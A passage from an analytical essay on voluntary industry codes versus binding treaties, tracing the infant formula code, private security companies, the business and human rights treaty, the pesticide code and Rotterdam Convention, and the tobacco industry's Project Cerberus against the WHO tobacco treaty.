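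The United States still cast the only vote against the code, which the assembly adopted on 21 May 1981 by 118 votes to 1, with Argentina, Japan and South Korea abstaining. The American government objected to the limits on advertising, which it considered incompatible with free speech, and to the WHO's involvement in regulating trade. Supporters of the code had given up the binding form without winning over the state whose objections had mattered most. But the non-binding form may have kept some European votes, and the United States could have opted out of a binding regulation anyway.

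Campaigners and governments then partly made up for the code's lack of legal force. The organisers ended the boycott in 1984 after Nestlé promised to follow the code in developing countries. Campaigners began another in 1988, saying the company had broken its promise. The code also asked governments to put its provisions into national law, and India did so in 1992 with an act that banned the advertising of infant formula.

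By March 2024, 146 of the WHO's 194 member states had made at least some of the code legally binding, according to a count by the WHO, UNICEF and the International Baby Food Action Network, a campaign group. The liner convention, by comparison, has 75 parties. But only 33 states had laws that substantially matched the whole code. A national law can leave out whatever a government or its formula industry dislikes, and other states have no right under the code to complain. Developing states had the votes for a stronger instrument in 1981, as they had in liner shipping, but they never decided to give up consensus and use those votes for a binding text.

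### Private security companies

Private security companies guard embassies, convoys and mines, often in countries at war. Their work attracted much more attention after September 2007, when guards from the American company Blackwater killed 17 civilians in Baghdad. In Geneva in November 2010, 58 companies signed the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers, which set rules on the use of force, the vetting of staff and the handling of complaints. The Swiss government had convened the talks on the code, and other governments and human rights groups took part alongside the industry. Since 2013 an association run jointly by companies, governments and campaign groups has monitored the member companies.

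Clients can give security companies a reason to join. Switzerland, for example, requires the companies it hires for work abroad to follow the code. A company that works for less demanding clients can decline to join and avoid the cost.

A group of UN experts on mercenaries proposed a convention in the same year as the code. It would have reserved some tasks, such as taking a direct part in combat, for states. In October 2010 the UN Human Rights Council set up a working group of governments to consider binding rules, against the votes of the United States and the European members. A new working group followed in 2017, whose mandate left open whether the result should be binding. In October 2023 the council extended the work by three years without settling that question.

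The tanker owners of 1969 expected a treaty and had reasons to want one, including the threat of strict and conflicting national laws. Security companies have not faced a comparable threat. The United States and Britain, two of the security industry's most important home countries and customers, have preferred to use contracts and the voluntary code.

### The business and human rights treaty

The closest successor to the abandoned UN code is a proposed treaty on business and human rights. Ecuador and South Africa put the idea to the Human Rights Council, which voted in June 2014 to open negotiations, by 20 votes to 14 with 13 abstentions. The council had endorsed voluntary Guiding Principles on the subject in 2011, and many rich states wanted to give those more time. By contrast, the mandate for the liner convention had passed a larger UN body with only three votes against.

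The twelfth round of talks took place in Geneva in October 2026. Friends of the Earth International was optimistic about the prospects in its press release *UN Binding Treaty negotiations kick off as Checkmate on corporate power nears*. But after a week the delegates had agreed only on a new timetable, with the next draft due in February 2027, according to *Menschenrechte in der Wirtschaft*, a report in the German daily taz.

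Some of the disputes go back to the 1970s. States disagree on whether the treaty or an investment agreement should prevail when the two conflict, and on where victims should be able to sue. If a European mining company's subsidiary poisons a river in Zambia, for example, the villagers might be able to sue only in Zambia, or also in the country where the parent company has its headquarters.

The developing states are more divided than they were over liner shipping. South Africa, Cuba, China, Pakistan and the Gulf states want the treaty to cover only transnational companies. South Africa points to its experience with foreign mining companies, while China and the Gulf states want to shield their own state-owned companies, much as the socialist states did in the 1970s. Brazil, Costa Rica and Uruguay side with the European Union and Britain, which want it to cover all companies. Qatar and Saudi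 Arabia, which have only recently become more active in the talks, also oppose any explicit mention of environmental damage.

The home states are not committed to the treaty either. The United States has left the talks. Celia Sudhoff, who followed the session for the campaign group Global Policy Forum Europe, says the European Union attends and makes statements but does not formally negotiate. A European Commission spokesman told taz that the EU was taking part constructively.

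National laws may give some of these governments a stronger reason to want a treaty. In 2021 Germany passed a law on human rights in supply chains, and in 2024 the EU adopted a directive on the same subject. Nine more countries, including Brazil, India, South Korea and Thailand, began work on similar laws in 2025 and 2026. Companies under such laws have a reason to want their competitors bound by the same rules, and the EU already argues that a treaty limited to transnational companies would distort competition. That reason has not yet been enough to bring the EU formally into the negotiations.

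## Pesticides: from a voluntary code to the Rotterdam Convention, 1982 to the present

Developing states made more progress on pesticides than on the conduct of multinational companies in general. They wanted a right to refuse chemicals that other countries had banned, and they won it in a voluntary code in 1989 and in a convention in 1998. Governments adopted the code in the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) after consulting the manufacturers, who did not write it. The manufacturers' international association, GIFAP, had published guidelines in the early 1980s, but these covered the safe handling and use of pesticides and gave importing states no right to refuse them.

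### Banned at home, sold abroad

Seven rich countries, led by West Germany and the United States, dominated pesticide exports in the 1980s. World sales doubled between 1977 and 1987 to $17 billion (Uram, 1990, *International Regulation of the Sale and Use of Pesticides*). Estimates from the early 1980s put accidental poisonings at 500,000 or more a year, with about 10,000 deaths, and a disproportionate share of both occurred in developing countries. People stored food and water in empty pesticide containers, and farm workers sprayed without protection in hot climates. But pesticides had also helped India grow enough food for itself and fight malaria, so governments had good reasons not to stop the trade altogether.

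The exporting states strictly regulated pesticides sold at home but hardly regulated those sold abroad. An American manufacturer could export a pesticide that it had no permission to sell in the United States if the foreign buyer signed a statement acknowledging this. The US Environmental Protection Agency forwarded the statement to the importing country's government as a notice, but the manufacturer could ship the pesticide without waiting for a reply. By one estimate, about 30 per cent of American pesticide exports had no permission for sale in the United States, though in some cases the manufacturer had never tried to sell the product there. In 1989 congressional auditors found that the agency had exempted most of these exports from the notice requirement.

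West Germany's 1986 law on pesticides exempted exports from its rules on registration and labelling. Sand (1993), in *To Treaty or Not to Treaty?*, calculated that the rules therefore applied to less than 0.25 per cent of the pesticides made in the country. The tonnages used in the calculation are impossibly large, probably because of a mistake in the units, but such a mistake would not affect the percentage.

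An importing state could always ban a pesticide under its own law. But many developing states had no laboratories to test pesticides and no system for registering them, and they might not know that another country had found a product too dangerous to use.

### The code of 1985 and the missing clause

In 1982 campaigners from several countries founded the Pesticide Action Network, and one of them, David Bull, published a book on pesticides and the poor in developing countries. *The International Code of Conduct on Pesticide Management* (Watts 2020), a briefing for the network, describes how Bull and others urged the FAO to write a code. The political scientist Peter Hough considers the code a response to the disaster at Bhopal in India, where a gas leak from an American-owned pesticide plant killed thousands of people in December 1984. Bhopal probably made the code more urgent, but the campaign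 for it was already two years old, and the gas came from a local factory rather than an imported product.

The FAO's member states adopted the code in November 1985. Under the code, manufacturers were expected to test their products properly, label them with clear warnings and give governments the test results. Governments were expected to regulate pesticides and stop traders from repacking them in food and drink containers. The code was meant mainly as a stopgap until countries had adequate laws of their own.

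Early drafts had also included prior informed consent, the principle that an importing state should learn when another country has banned or severely restricted a pesticide and can then refuse to receive it. Uram reports that the clause was deleted under pressure from industry, and that developing states tried at the last minute to restore it but failed. They accepted the code anyway but put their objection on record and asked for a revision.

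Developing states outnumbered the exporting countries in the FAO, and Uram thinks this was why the rich states had sought a compromise. The same majority kept pressing the issue after 1985, and in November 1987 the FAO's conference resolved to add prior informed consent to the code within two years. A survey in 1988 strengthened the case for it. Of the 115 countries that replied, 84 developing countries said they lacked the resources to control pesticides and follow the code fully. The conference amended the code in November 1989. That year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) made the same change to its London Guidelines, a voluntary text that also covered industrial chemicals.

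### How the voluntary procedure worked

The FAO and UNEP ran the procedure together. For pesticides, each participating state named an authority to send and receive notices. When a state banned or severely restricted a pesticide for health or environmental reasons, its authority told the FAO. The FAO then wrote a guidance document on the pesticide's uses, toxicity and legal status in other countries. Importing states had 90 days to say whether they would accept the pesticide. The FAO passed their answers to the exporting states, which informed their companies.

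If an importing state did not reply, trade continued as before. A state that permanently refused a pesticide also had to stop domestic production of it, so it could not use the procedure to protect a local manufacturer from foreign competition.

The FAO could not penalise a company that ignored a refusal. The European Community partly filled this gap in July 1992 with a regulation that made the procedure Community law. Several of the largest exporting countries were members, so the regulation legally bound many exporters well before there was a treaty.

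### The voluntary years as a trial

The voluntary procedure let governments find out what they could manage before they made binding promises. In 1989, nobody knew how many bans governments would report or whether importing states had enough staff to respond. *The Use and Effectiveness of Nonbinding Instruments* (Victor 1997) uses the procedure as one of several examples in studying which commitments work best when states are unsure what to promise.

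The trial produced less evidence than it could have. Victor considered the lack of data a major failing of the voluntary procedure, because it made it very hard to tell how well the procedure had worked. He thought the treaty's negotiators were about to repeat the mistake. He also accepted that nobody could be certain what would have happened if the procedure had been binding from the start.

Governments did learn from the trial where its administration was failing. In the treaty talks of May 1997, Canada pointed out that many countries had not answered the secretariat's requests under the voluntary system, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 26–30 May 1997* (1997). Namibia warned against covering more kinds of chemicals, since developing countries could barely handle their existing work. The European Community drew a more positive lesson, that a ban in one country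 had often led others to act on the same chemical.

An FAO official told the final round of talks in March 1998 that the voluntary procedure had helped remove many pesticides from the market, but that only a widely adopted convention could protect health and the environment effectively. The FAO had helped run the procedure and would help run the treaty, so it had an interest in both claims. The missing data make it difficult to check whether the procedure helped remove many pesticides.

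### Why the manufacturers changed sides

The chemical industry had opposed prior informed consent even in a voluntary code, but by the early 1990s it supported a binding version. Hough attributes the change to fear of the alternatives, above all a ban on exports. Throughout the 1980s, members of the US Congress had introduced bills to stop the export of unregistered pesticides, and Congress debated another in 1991 and 1992. An export ban would end all foreign sales of a product, whereas prior informed consent would let the manufacturer keep selling it wherever the importing state agreed.

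The European regulation of 1992 probably gave some companies a further reason to support a treaty, because it would put their competitors elsewhere under the same duty. The voluntary procedure may also have helped, since it had been running since 1989 and the trade had continued.

The industry's support had limits. In 1997 the European Community proposed extending the rules on acutely hazardous pesticides to products with other severe effects in developing countries. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association objected that such effects were hard to define. The Global Crop Protection Federation (formerly GIFAP) wanted states to report final bans but not interim ones. These positions fit Hough's explanation, because companies that wanted a treaty mainly to avoid an export ban had good reason to keep it narrow.

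### From Rio to Rotterdam

In June 1992 governments at the UN environment conference in Rio de Janeiro asked for all states to take part in the procedure by 2000, "including possible mandatory applications". Sand noted soon after the conference that the wording was only "possible". An introduction to the convention's text (UNEP/FAO, 2019) overstates the request by describing it as a call for a legally binding instrument. The mandate came later, when the FAO's council told its secretariat in November 1994 to prepare a draft convention and UNEP's governing council authorised negotiations in May 1995.

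A committee chaired by Maria Celina de Azevedo Rodrigues of Brazil met five times between March 1996 and March 1998. Governments had hoped to finish by the end of 1997, but making an existing procedure binding proved harder than expected, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–14 March 1998* (1998). The American delegation wanted to do little more than make current practice binding, while the Europeans also wanted to improve it.

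One of the main disputes was how many countries had to ban a chemical before the procedure applied to it. Canada proposed five, from at least three regions of the world, to make sure the problem was global. The European Community thought one was enough, and Brazil, Argentina, the Philippines and others agreed. Pesticides Trust, a British campaign group, pointed out that some regions lacked the technical capacity for rigorous assessments, so a regional requirement could keep dangerous chemicals off the list. Switzerland suggested more than one country as a compromise, and China, India, Nigeria and several other developing states supported it. The final text requires bans or severe restrictions in two regions.

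African delegations also asked for the convention to give states shared but differentiated responsibility, which usually means that richer states accept heavier duties. The United States opposed this on the grounds that most countries would be both importers and exporters. The convention mentions only shared responsibility.

Ministers and officials from nearly 100 countries adopted the Rotterdam Convention on 10 September 1998. It needed 50 ratifications to take effect, regardless of those countries' share of the chemical trade, and entered into force on 24 February 2004. By May 2025 it had 167 parties, but the United States had still not joined.

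In 1998 governments changed the voluntary procedure to match the convention and agreed to run it in that form until the treaty took effect, according to UNEP's *Rotterdam Convention on the Prior Informed Consent Procedure* (1999). This amounted to a second trial, this time of the treaty's own rules. Krueger (2000), in *Information in International Environmental Governance*, found that the legally binding procedure had made the exchange of information clearer and more transparent, and that it was most useful to countries that could not obtain the information themselves. The convention did not yet bind anyone in 2000, so these improvements must have come from better rules, which governments were still following voluntarily.

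GRID-Arendal's *The Rotterdam Convention* records that the voluntary procedure ended on 24 February 2006, two years after the convention took effect. This overlap gave states that had not yet joined time to do so. Victims of oil spills had no such overlap when the tanker schemes closed in 1997.

### One chemical through the procedure

The convention gave exporting states a legal duty to respect refusals and changed most of the other steps:

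| | Voluntary procedure, 1989 | Convention, 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the process for a pesticide | A ban or severe restriction in one state, or selection by an FAO expert panel | Bans or severe restrictions in two regions, or a developing state's report of harm from a severely hazardous formulation |
| Who decides | The FAO prepares a guidance document for each case | An expert committee recommends listing, and the parties decide by consensus |
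| Time to reply | 90 days | Nine months |
| If an importing state does not reply | Trade continues as before | Exports stop for a year, unless the state has registered or already used the chemical, or expressly agrees |
| If it refuses | Exporting states inform their companies | Exporting states must make their companies comply |

Carbosulfan, an insecticide used on rice, cotton and vegetables that is toxic to people and wildlife, shows how long listing under the convention can take. The Chemical Review Committee, the convention's group of government-appointed experts, checked the reported bans against the treaty's criteria, prepared a guidance document and recommended listing. The parties failed to agree on listing it in 2022 and 2023. In May 2025 no party objected, and the listing took effect on 22 October 2025, the date set in the decision (United Nations, 2025).

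Suppose Kenya decided to refuse carbosulfan and told the secretariat in January 2026. The secretariat reports these decisions to all parties every six months, so exporting states might learn of the refusal in June. They would then have up to six months to make their companies comply, so the process could last until December 2026, more than a year after the listing. Kenya could ban the insecticide under its own law at any time, but the convention also requires the exporting state to stop the shipment before it leaves. This matters most where customs officers cannot easily tell one chemical from another. Kenya would also have to refuse carbosulfan from every other country and ban its production for domestic use.

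Countries that want carbosulfan can still buy it, because listing a chemical does not ban it. The duty on exporting states does not always work either. Boston University's *The Effectiveness of Global Chemicals Treaties* describes a study that documented both legal and illegal exports of chemicals under the convention.

### What remained of the code

The treaty replaced only the consent procedure in the FAO code. When governments revised the code in November 2002, they treated its consent provisions as "redundant", according to the preface to FAO's *International Code of Conduct on the Distribution and Use of Pesticides* (2003). They rewrote Article 9, which had contained the procedure, as a general article on exchanging information. The other articles still covered testing, labelling, storage, advertising and the disposal of containers, on which there was no comparable treaty.

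According to the preface, far fewer countries now lacked pesticide laws, but many did not enforce them, and highly hazardous products were still widely on sale. The revised code also dropped the term "safe use", because many people doubted that small farmers in hot countries could use the most dangerous pesticides safely. A further revision, FAO's *International Code of Conduct on Pesticides Management* (2012), renamed the code and extended it to cover more health and environmental risks. The FAO and the World Health Organization now publish it jointly.

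The surviving articles have no procedure for dealing with breaches. In October 2015 campaign groups complained to the code's expert panel about how Bayer and Syngenta sold pesticides in the Indian state of Punjab. One Bayer product lacked a warning about harm to unborn children that appeared on its British packaging. The groups asked the panel to recommend that the companies withdraw badly labelled products and train farmers and dealers. The panel made no recommendations to the companies or the Indian government, and mainly discussed how to handle such complaints. Watts cites this case to support the Pesticide Action Network's demand for a binding code, and a branch of the network was among the complainants. But the panel has only advisory powers, so it could not have ordered the companies to act even if it had fully agreed with the complaint.

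### Listing by consensus

The convention's list grew from 27 chemicals in 1998 to 39 in 2006 and 56 by 2025. The binding procedure is weaker in one respect than the voluntary one it replaced, because adding a chemical requires consensus and a single party can therefore block it. Under the voluntary procedure of 1989, the FAO prepared a guidance document for every pesticide reported to it, so no state could block a notice about another state's ban.

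The parties had ten candidates before them in Geneva in the spring of 2025. They agreed on carbosulfan and on concentrated forms of fenthion, which protects crops from huge flocks of birds but can also poison other animals and people. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) records what happened to the other eight:

| Chemical | Main use | Opposition in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
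| Acetochlor | Weedkiller | Several parties |
| Chlorpyrifos | Insecticide | Russia |
| Chrysotile asbestos | Building materials | Six parties |
| Iprodione | Fungicide | Argentina, Ecuador, Guatemala, Iran |
| Mercury | Industrial processes | Argentina, Kyrgyzstan, Russia |
| Methyl bromide | Pest control | Iran and Russia, with a reservation by India |
| Paraquat | Weedkiller | Argentina, Ecuador, Guatemala, Paraguay, Venezuela |
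| Paraquat dichloride formulations | Weedkiller | The same five and Guyana |

The parties to the Rotterdam Convention agreed in 2006 that chrysotile asbestos met all the criteria for listing, but they have still not listed it. On 4 May 2025 the parties to the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants that was meeting at the same time as the Rotterdam Convention, agreed to end the production and use of chlorpyrifos, with exemptions for certain crops and pests. Four days later the Rotterdam parties could not agree even to require consent for its export.

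Many of the states that block listings are developing countries. In the 1980s developing states mostly bargained as pesticide importers, but Argentina, Ecuador and Guatemala are also large crop exporters. Uruguay and Venezuela opposed listing paraquat because they thought a listing would hinder trade, according to Down To Earth's *Rotterdam Convention deadlocked on chlorpyrifos as countries resist transparency*.

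Part of the worry comes from the surviving FAO code. Its definition of a highly hazardous pesticide includes chemicals listed in binding international agreements, and private certification bodies may refuse to certify farms that use such pesticides. A fruit grower in Ecuador could lose a certificate, and then a European customer, because of a listing that was only meant to inform importing governments. Brazil wanted the FAO and the World Health Organization to stop using the convention's list in this way. The European Union replied that the parties could not dictate to other organisations. Observers said the main certification bodies already treated the blocked chemicals as hazardous. If the observers are right, keeping a chemical off the list does little to help the growers. The parties settled for inviting the two organisations' expert panel to discuss the definition.

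In 2023, supporters of listing tried to get round the veto by proposing a new annex for chemicals that met the criteria but had failed to win consensus. The consent procedure for these chemicals would apply only among states that ratified the change. The proposal narrowly missed the three-quarters majority needed for such an amendment. In 2025, Kazakhstan took the opposite approach, proposing that the conference drop any agenda item still unsettled after three meetings, but it withdrew the proposal after a debate.

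Even when a chemical's listing is blocked, a party that has banned it at home must notify an importing party before the first export and then once a year. But the importing state gets no guidance document, and the convention does not require the exporting state to enforce a refusal. This mainly hurts countries without the means to assess chemicals themselves, which Krueger found had the most to gain. The eight chemicals go back to the next conference, in 2027.

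## Tobacco companies' marketing code and the tobacco treaty, 1997–2005

Pesticide makers accepted a binding treaty because they feared an export ban more. The big cigarette companies had no such reason to accept one, since the World Health Organization's proposed treaty aimed to reduce cigarette sales. Between 1999 and 2001, three of them planned a voluntary code to replace the treaty.

The WHO's members, who had settled for a voluntary code on baby formula in 1981, first asked for work on a tobacco convention in 1996. Little happened until Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway, became the organisation's director-general in 1998 and made tobacco a priority. Formal negotiations on the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control opened in October 2000. *Redressing the Corporate Cultivation of Consumption* points out that the WHO had never before used its power to make treaties.

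### Company papers from the courts

Evidence of pre-emption usually comes from the timing of a code and from what participants said afterwards. For tobacco, researchers can read the companies' own memos. In 1998, Minnesota and a health insurer settled a lawsuit against the main American manufacturers, and 46 states reached a separate settlement with them. The cases made millions of internal documents public. The University of California, San Francisco, built an online archive for them in 2002, now called *Truth Tobacco Industry Documents*.

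Two studies cover the treaty years in most detail. Mamudu, Hammond and Glantz (2008), in *Project Cerberus*, retrieved about 1,200 documents and used 136 of them to reconstruct the plan for a voluntary code. Weishaar, Collin and colleagues (2012), in *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector*, studied the companies' whole campaign against the treaty. They began with broad search terms, then followed up the names and meetings they found. They searched in German as well as English because Germany was reputed to be an industry ally. They reviewed more than 4,500 documents, judged 1,366 relevant and drew on 119 in the paper. Of these, 84 came from British American Tobacco (BAT), 28 from Philip Morris and none from Japan Tobacco, which is one reason BAT appears so often below.

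The archive also holds relatively few papers from the years of the negotiations, and the companies withheld most of their legal advice as privileged. The memos show what executives and consultants hoped to achieve, which may be very different from what happened.

Some of the researchers had also taken part in the events. Hammond led the lobbying committee of the Framework Convention Alliance, a coalition of campaign groups formed to support the treaty, and Glantz discussed the text with Brundtland during the last round of talks. They disclosed this in a later paper. Their sympathies may have affected which documents they chose, but anyone can look up the originals.

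### Project Cerberus

The companies took the treaty seriously from the start. One internal paper quoted by Weishaar and colleagues called it an "unprecedented challenge to the tobacco industry's freedom to continue doing business". BAT's regulatory staff thought governments and campaigners wanted global rules because they believed the industry could not regulate itself. If so, a convincing system of self-regulation might weaken the demand for such rules.

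BAT, Philip Morris and Japan Tobacco International, the foreign arm of Japan Tobacco, worked on such a system under the name Project Cerberus. According to Mamudu and colleagues, they wanted a worldwide voluntary code, an independent body to audit compliance, and a public focus on preventing young people from smoking. The focus on youth suited the companies because it was hard to object to and left advertising to adults untouched. Tobacco Tactics, a research website at the University of Bath, reports that the accounting firm KPMG worked for BAT on presenting the industry as socially responsible. The site describes the audited advertising code as BAT's backup to a broader voluntary regime.

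The code that the companies announced in September 2001 left out the auditor, which was the strongest part of the plan. Disagreement among the three companies may partly explain this. Philip Morris said publicly that it broadly sympathised with the treaty while the other two openly opposed it, and Weishaar and colleagues found that this caused conflict between them. The companies may also have wanted to avoid an independent record of breaches that regulators and opposing lawyers could use, since company papers had already done the industry great damage in court. Both explanations are inferences from the companies' situation rather than reasons they gave.

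### The standards of September 2001

The companies called their code the International Tobacco Products Marketing Standards. BBC News' *Tobacco firms plan advertising limits* (2001) reported that they planned to have it in place by the end of 2002 and that four smaller manufacturers, including Thailand's state tobacco monopoly, had joined them. The BBC also reported that the companies would stop all television and radio advertising, but the code allowed advertisements on channels that checked that every viewer or listener was an adult.

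The companies' standards restricted advertising according to who was likely to see it. But the treaty that governments adopted in 2003 covers any commercial communication with the aim or likely effect of promoting tobacco, whatever the age of the audience (WHO, 2003).

| | Companies' standards, 2001 | Article 13 of the treaty, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Television and radio | Allowed if everyone with access to the channel has proved that they are an adult | Ban within five years of joining |
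| Newspapers and magazines | Allowed if at least 75 per cent of readers are adults | Ban within five years |
| Billboards | Allowed if at least 100 metres from a school | Ban within five years |
| Sponsorship | From December 2006, only for events with a mainly adult audience | Ban within five years |
| Exceptions | National law prevails where it is stricter | A state whose constitution rules out a full ban must restrict advertising instead |

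A magazine with a million readers could have 240,000 under 18 and still pass the 75 per cent test. In a country that had joined the treaty and had no constitutional obstacle to a ban, the same magazine could not carry any tobacco advertising.

The WHO answered on 1 November 2001, three weeks before the next round of talks, with *Member states need to take action against tobacco advertising* (2001), which called the initiative neither new nor effective. Philip Morris had been promoting a similar international code for years. The WHO argued that no country had managed to keep tobacco advertising away from children while allowing it for adults, because no advertisement can reach 19-year-olds without also reaching 17-year-olds. It listed seven countries, including Canada, South Africa and Thailand, that had tried voluntary agreements and then replaced them with legal bans. It also complained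 that the companies had no plans to evaluate the results of their standards.

The WHO was a party to the dispute, but it could also quote the investment bank Credit Suisse First Boston, which was writing for potential buyers of tobacco shares. The bank's analysts thought the companies could be trying to counter the WHO's proposals, and noted that many countries already had laws stricter than the companies' standards. Britain's health department was not persuaded either. A spokesman told Marketing Week, in *Government rebuffs tobacco ad standards*, that the government had promised voters a ban on tobacco advertising and that its voluntary agreement with manufacturers had lapsed.

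### Did the companies want workable common rules?

The companies said they wanted sensible rules that everyone could apply. BAT proposed a forum in which industry, government and health groups would agree on what counted as responsible marketing. It also offered to fund independent research on whether particular kinds of marketing led teenagers to smoke, and to revise the voluntary code based on the results. *Corporate Social Responsibility and Access to Policy Élites* (Fooks, Gilmore and colleagues, 2011) reproduces these proposals. The standards could have been an improvement for countries with no advertising laws, because a company could change its marketing there at once, while a treaty would take years to reach them.

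The internal papers make it doubtful that the companies mainly wanted common rules. BAT commissioned two legal opinions on whether the WHO had the authority to negotiate a tobacco treaty. The lawyers accepted in both that it did, but Weishaar and colleagues found that BAT kept questioning that authority. BAT also discussed with its rivals how to slow the talks down, and looked for governments that would ask for more time, more evidence or a study of the economic effects. Philip Morris expressed sympathy for the treaty in public, but wanted allies who could "be more aggressive in opposing" it.

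The companies had also used voluntary codes against national laws. In India, the manufacturers' association promoted its own advertising code in the early 1990s, before the health ministry introduced a bill in December 1994 to ban advertising. Shabanji Opukah, a manager at BAT in London, guided the code's drafting. The Indian advertising industry's standards council then proposed a stricter code, but the manufacturers rejected it because, among other things, it would have banned celebrity testimonials, according to *Tobacco industry thwarts ad ban legislation in India in the 1990s*. These common rules came from a body outside government that didn't want to abolish tobacco advertising, so the manufacturers can't have objected only to bans on advertising or to the WHO.

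The motive is clearer in the papers from Lebanon. After American health officials discussed an advertising ban with the health minister in 2000, industry representatives planned to list marketing practices they could give up, preferably by voluntary agreement. They hoped this would settle the matter "for many years to come", according to *The tobacco industry's thwarting of marketing restrictions and health warnings in Lebanon*.

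Some managers may still have believed in the standards, and a company can want both tidier marketing rules and a weaker treaty. But when these aims conflicted, as they did over the auditor and the stricter Indian code, the companies chose the weaker rules.

The standards seem to have had little influence on the negotiations. Company promises may have helped managers gain access to national officials, but Weishaar and colleagues found no sign in the documents that the promises changed the international talks much. Delegates also had good reason to be suspicious when the standards appeared in September 2001. A WHO inquiry had already found that tobacco companies had worked together to obstruct tobacco control, and in May of that year the World Health Assembly had asked for governments to be kept informed of any further attempts.

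### The blocs in the treaty talks

The industry's main argument to developing states was that tobacco control was a concern of rich countries. Roger Bate, an economist with long-standing ties to the industry, suggested to Philip Morris in 1998 that experts on malaria could help create tension between poor and rich countries. "We can divide our opponents and win," he wrote. In 1999 BAT's chairman, Martin Broughton, told the World Economic Forum that the real issues in developing countries were problems such as malnutrition and infant mortality.

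Most developing states were not convinced. Brazil, one of the world's largest tobacco growers, provided both chairs of the negotiations. Celso Amorim, its ambassador in Geneva, led them until 2002, when Luiz Felipe de Seixas Corrêa took over. *Brazil and the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* argues that the country's support helped rebut the claim that tobacco was a "first world issue". Campaign groups also helped, and *Civil society and the negotiation of the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Mamudu and Glantz, 2009) describes how they organised across countries to influence delegations.

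Developing states worked mainly through the WHO's regional groups rather than the Group of 77. African delegates agreed on a common position in Johannesburg in March 2001, and the South-East Asian group also coordinated its demands. Both groups were among the strongest supporters of a full advertising ban and of a rule giving health priority over trade. They also wanted money to help poorer states carry out the treaty.

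Tobacco-growing states were divided over the treaty. Brazil and India supported a strong one. Zimbabwe opposed any treaty, although it joined in 2015, as *Tobacco is "our industry and we must support it"* records. Of the six African countries compared in *Influence of the WHO framework convention on tobacco control on tobacco legislation*, only Malawi, where tobacco was the main export, was outside the treaty at the time. In Argentina, the industry lobbied successfully for two resolutions against any treaty that would regulate local tobacco production. Argentina signed the convention in September 2003 but had not ratified it by 2012.

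Growers had a real interest in the outcome, but the companies also used them to argue against the treaty. Manufacturers had set up the International Tobacco Growers' Association, which warned that the treaty could have disastrous consequences for millions of people. Opukah, who had guided the Indian code, wrote in 1999 that the association was supposed to work for BAT "at extreme arms length" and that the company should be in the "driver's seat". A World Bank report that year found that tobacco control would benefit most national economies. A slow fall in demand would still hurt countries such as Malawi more than most, so the growers' fears had some basis even where the companies exaggerated them.

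Several rich countries wanted a weaker text. Germany objected to a full advertising ban, and in October 2000 it had persuaded the European Court of Justice to strike down the European Union's ban. BAT counted Germany among its key countries, along with Russia, Spain and Turkey. Japan's government, the majority owner of Japan Tobacco, preferred wording that left each state more discretion. The United States objected to a full ban because its constitution protects commercial speech. It also wanted to let states make reservations, so that they could join without accepting every article.

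The final text gave each side part of what it wanted:

- **Advertising.** The supporters of a full ban won, but each state must apply it "in accordance with its constitution or constitutional principles". This met the American and German objections without lowering the standard for other countries.
- **Trade.** The rule that health should come before trade disappeared from the articles. The preamble says only that the parties are determined to give priority to their right to protect public health.
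- **Money.** The treaty encourages financial help for developing states but did not create the fund that many of them had wanted.
- **Reservations.** States may not make any.

The loss of the trade rule had support beyond the tobacco companies, which had commissioned several legal analyses to show that the treaty would break trade law. Mamudu, Hammond and Glantz (2011), in *International trade versus public health during the FCTC negotiations, 1999-2003*, found that some governments in favour of a strong treaty had also opposed the rule because they feared that other states would use health as a pretext for protecting their own producers. Some health advocates accepted its removal because they expected health to prevail in future disputes anyway. Hammond had lobbied for the treaty, so he had no obvious reason to play down the industry's influence on this point.

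The World Health Assembly adopted the convention unanimously on 21 May 2003, and it gained 168 signatories, according to *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*. It needed 40 ratifications to take effect, regardless of how much tobacco those countries grew or sold. It entered into force on 27 February 2005, 21 months after its adoption, while the liner shipping convention took nine and a half years. The United States signed in May 2004 but, according to SourceWatch's *Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, never ratified it.

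Some voluntary codes remained in use after the treaty. Japan joined the treaty but still had no legal ban on tobacco advertising while preparing for the 2020 Olympic Games. It relied on its manufacturers' association's code, written in 1989 and revised in 2007, according to *The status and future directions of comprehensive tobacco control policies*. The code did not cover advertisements that promoted a tobacco company rather than a brand. BAT also maintains its own rules, which now cover nicotine products as well as tobacco, according to *marketing our products responsibly*. A company code can still matter for newer products in countries whose bans cover only tobacco.

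### Keeping the industry out

Companies and their insurers helped shape the oil-spill conventions, and the chemical industry commented on drafts of the Rotterdam Convention. The WHO let tobacco companies speak at public hearings in October 2000 but gave them no seat in the negotiations. The companies still followed the talks, in part through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. A former Imperial Tobacco employee attended for ISO, and Weishaar and colleagues found that the companies valued the organisation as a source of information.

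Article 5.3 of the treaty requires governments, when they make or carry out tobacco policy, to protect it "from commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry", in accordance with national law. Because the article is only one sentence long, the parties adopted guidelines in 2008 on how to apply it, which Tobacco Tactics summarises in *FCTC Regulations on the Need to Protect Public Health Policies*. Under the guidelines, governments should meet the industry only when necessary to regulate it, and in public where possible. They should also not accept an industry-drafted code as a substitute for enforceable law, which would apply to any new code like the one from Project Cerberus.

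Under the guidelines, a health ministry drafting a rule on warning labels can ask manufacturers how long they need to change their packaging, and publish a record of the meeting. It should not put them on the committee that decides how large the warnings will be. A government that owns a tobacco company should treat that company the same way, which is difficult for a finance ministry that depends on the dividends.

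The different treatment of the industries makes sense given what each treaty was for. Tanker owners could comply with the oil conventions and carry as much oil as before, and governments needed the owners' insurers to tell them what cover was available. A cigarette company cannot help a tobacco treaty succeed without losing customers. Its technical knowledge of, for example, smuggling or manufacturing may still be useful, but governments can get that by asking specific questions.

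Critics say the parties have taken the exclusion too far. Before the treaty's conference in Geneva in November 2025, allAfrica's *Reforming the FCTC* (2025) reported that some scientists, journalists and campaign groups, as well as the industry, were asking to take part. The case for admitting people without ties to the companies is stronger than the case for admitting the companies. But it is hard to tell who has such ties, since the internal papers show that the industry recruited economists, think-tanks and farmers' groups to make its arguments.

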